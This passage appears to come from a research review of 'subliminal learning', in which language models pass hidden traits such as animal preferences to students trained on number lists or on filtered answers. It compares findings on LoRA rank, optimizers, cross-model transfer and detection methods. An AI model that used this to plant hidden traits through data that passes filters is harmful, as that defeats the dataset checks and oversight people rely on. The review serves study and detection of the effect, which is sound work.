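Many of these studies fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small adapter added to them. The adapter's rank limits how many directions each weight matrix can change in. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight freely.

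Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, corrected part of this result by choosing the best learning rate separately for each rank. Transfer then fell steadily as the rank rose from 1 to 256. When trained on the same 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3% of the time. Full fine-tuning could also transfer the preference, but it needed orders of magnitude more data than a rank-2 adapter.

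Researchers also disagree about which optimizers allow transfer. Blank and colleagues concluded that the optimizer must rescale the update for each weight. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, obtained transfer with plain gradient descent and full fine-tuning, using a much higher learning rate and a small Pythia model with 160 million weights.

A transferred trait may appear only under the conditions used in training. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher that preferred wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. With that prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers about its favorite animal, compared with 13.0% with no system prompt. With Qwen's default prompt, the rate was 0.9%, so a test using that prompt alone would have missed the preference.

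### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights. Liu and colleagues' results mostly agree, even though they trained each student on the 10,000 of 40,000 lists with the largest gaps by that student's own measure. Gemma students named the owl 29.3% of the time after training on numbers generated by Gemma, but only 2.1% after training on Qwen's and 1.5% after training on Llama's.

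Tang and colleagues did find transfer between different models, but it was usually much weaker. They trained thousands of students with many different settings and counted those that gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student. The table shows how often this happened and the typical increase in probability when it did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, percentage points |
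|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

This method can detect an increase of one or two points, which a test that counts named animals could easily miss. The signal may also be less model-specific in small Pythia models. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger, instruction-tuned models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect.

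*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov et al., 2026) reports clearer transfer between models. The teacher models answered ordinary instructions instead of continuing number lists, and the researchers filtered out every answer that seemed to refer to the preference. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, cite this as evidence that traits can transfer between models when the prompts are semantically broad.

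A preference can also show in more ways when the prompts are broad. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, compared the meaning of answers to such prompts with that of ordinary answers and looked for the topic that best matched the difference. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.83 at identifying the hidden topic when they knew which model the teacher was, and 0.46 when they didn't. A student from another model family could therefore be learning from faint traces of meaning that the filters missed and that number lists don't contain.

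Broad prompts are not always enough for a trait to pass between model families. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students trained on the filtered answers of a teacher that was better at counting letters improved at the task by 16.8 to 32.5 percentage points, while a control student did not improve. A student from a different model family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Ordinary answers probably contain few hints about how to count letters, though they may contain hints of a fondness for the United Kingdom.

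### What decides the effect of the data

Training on the same lists of numbers can give one student network a preference for owls and leave another unchanged. Neither the data nor a student's agreement with the teacher on that data determines the function the student learns. Goodman's riddle implies that this is possible for any finite data set, and subliminal learning is an example of this in ordinary training.

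*Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) reports a preliminary experiment without a teacher. Long and Paulo trained models on uniformly random numbers and could change a model's favorite animal just by excluding selected numbers from the training loss. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between copies trained with different seeds, so a list of numbers is linked to an animal, such as the elephant, only relative to a particular set of weights.

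Feng and colleagues' comparison is the best evidence for the inductive-bias view. Their students had the same data and the same starting weights, so only the training method can explain the difference between 3% and 87%. Penalizing large weight changes and using more varied data also strengthened transfer. Feng and colleagues suggest that all of these favor simpler solutions, and that "write like a cat lover" is a simpler way to fit the numbers than many small, separate adjustments.

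Hu and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They searched for the system prompt that made a set of number lists most probable, and 18 of 20 searches produced a prompt that named the right animal. The method also worked on lists from which students had learned no preference. Some of those students acquired the preference when the training was changed, for example by updating only the weights that represent individual tokens. The data therefore contained the information, relative to that model, but the usual training method didn't lead the student to use it.

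Supporters of the mechanism view can argue that the bias in fine-tuning comes largely from the starting network's mechanism. On this view, owls and certain numbers are linked only because of how that network's internal parts connect them, so someone who examined the network could predict which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues made such predictions for 16 animals by adding each animal's steering vector to an untrained student. The better a vector worked, the more its animal tended to transfer, with a correlation of 0.75 in Qwen. But Tang and colleagues found in Pythia that the strength of the teacher's preference for an animal predicted transfer about as well. After they controlled for that preference, the steering test had no detectable relationship with transfer.

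Examining a model's weights may be more useful when nobody knows which trait to test for. Egan and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one model on several unrelated tasks, using answers from the same teacher. A hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way each time, while skills should change them differently for each task. When the researchers isolated and amplified the most consistent change, the model began to mention the teacher's favorite animal in answers to unrelated questions. The method assumes that none of the tasks requires the trait, and someone still has to read the amplified model's answers to identify the trait.
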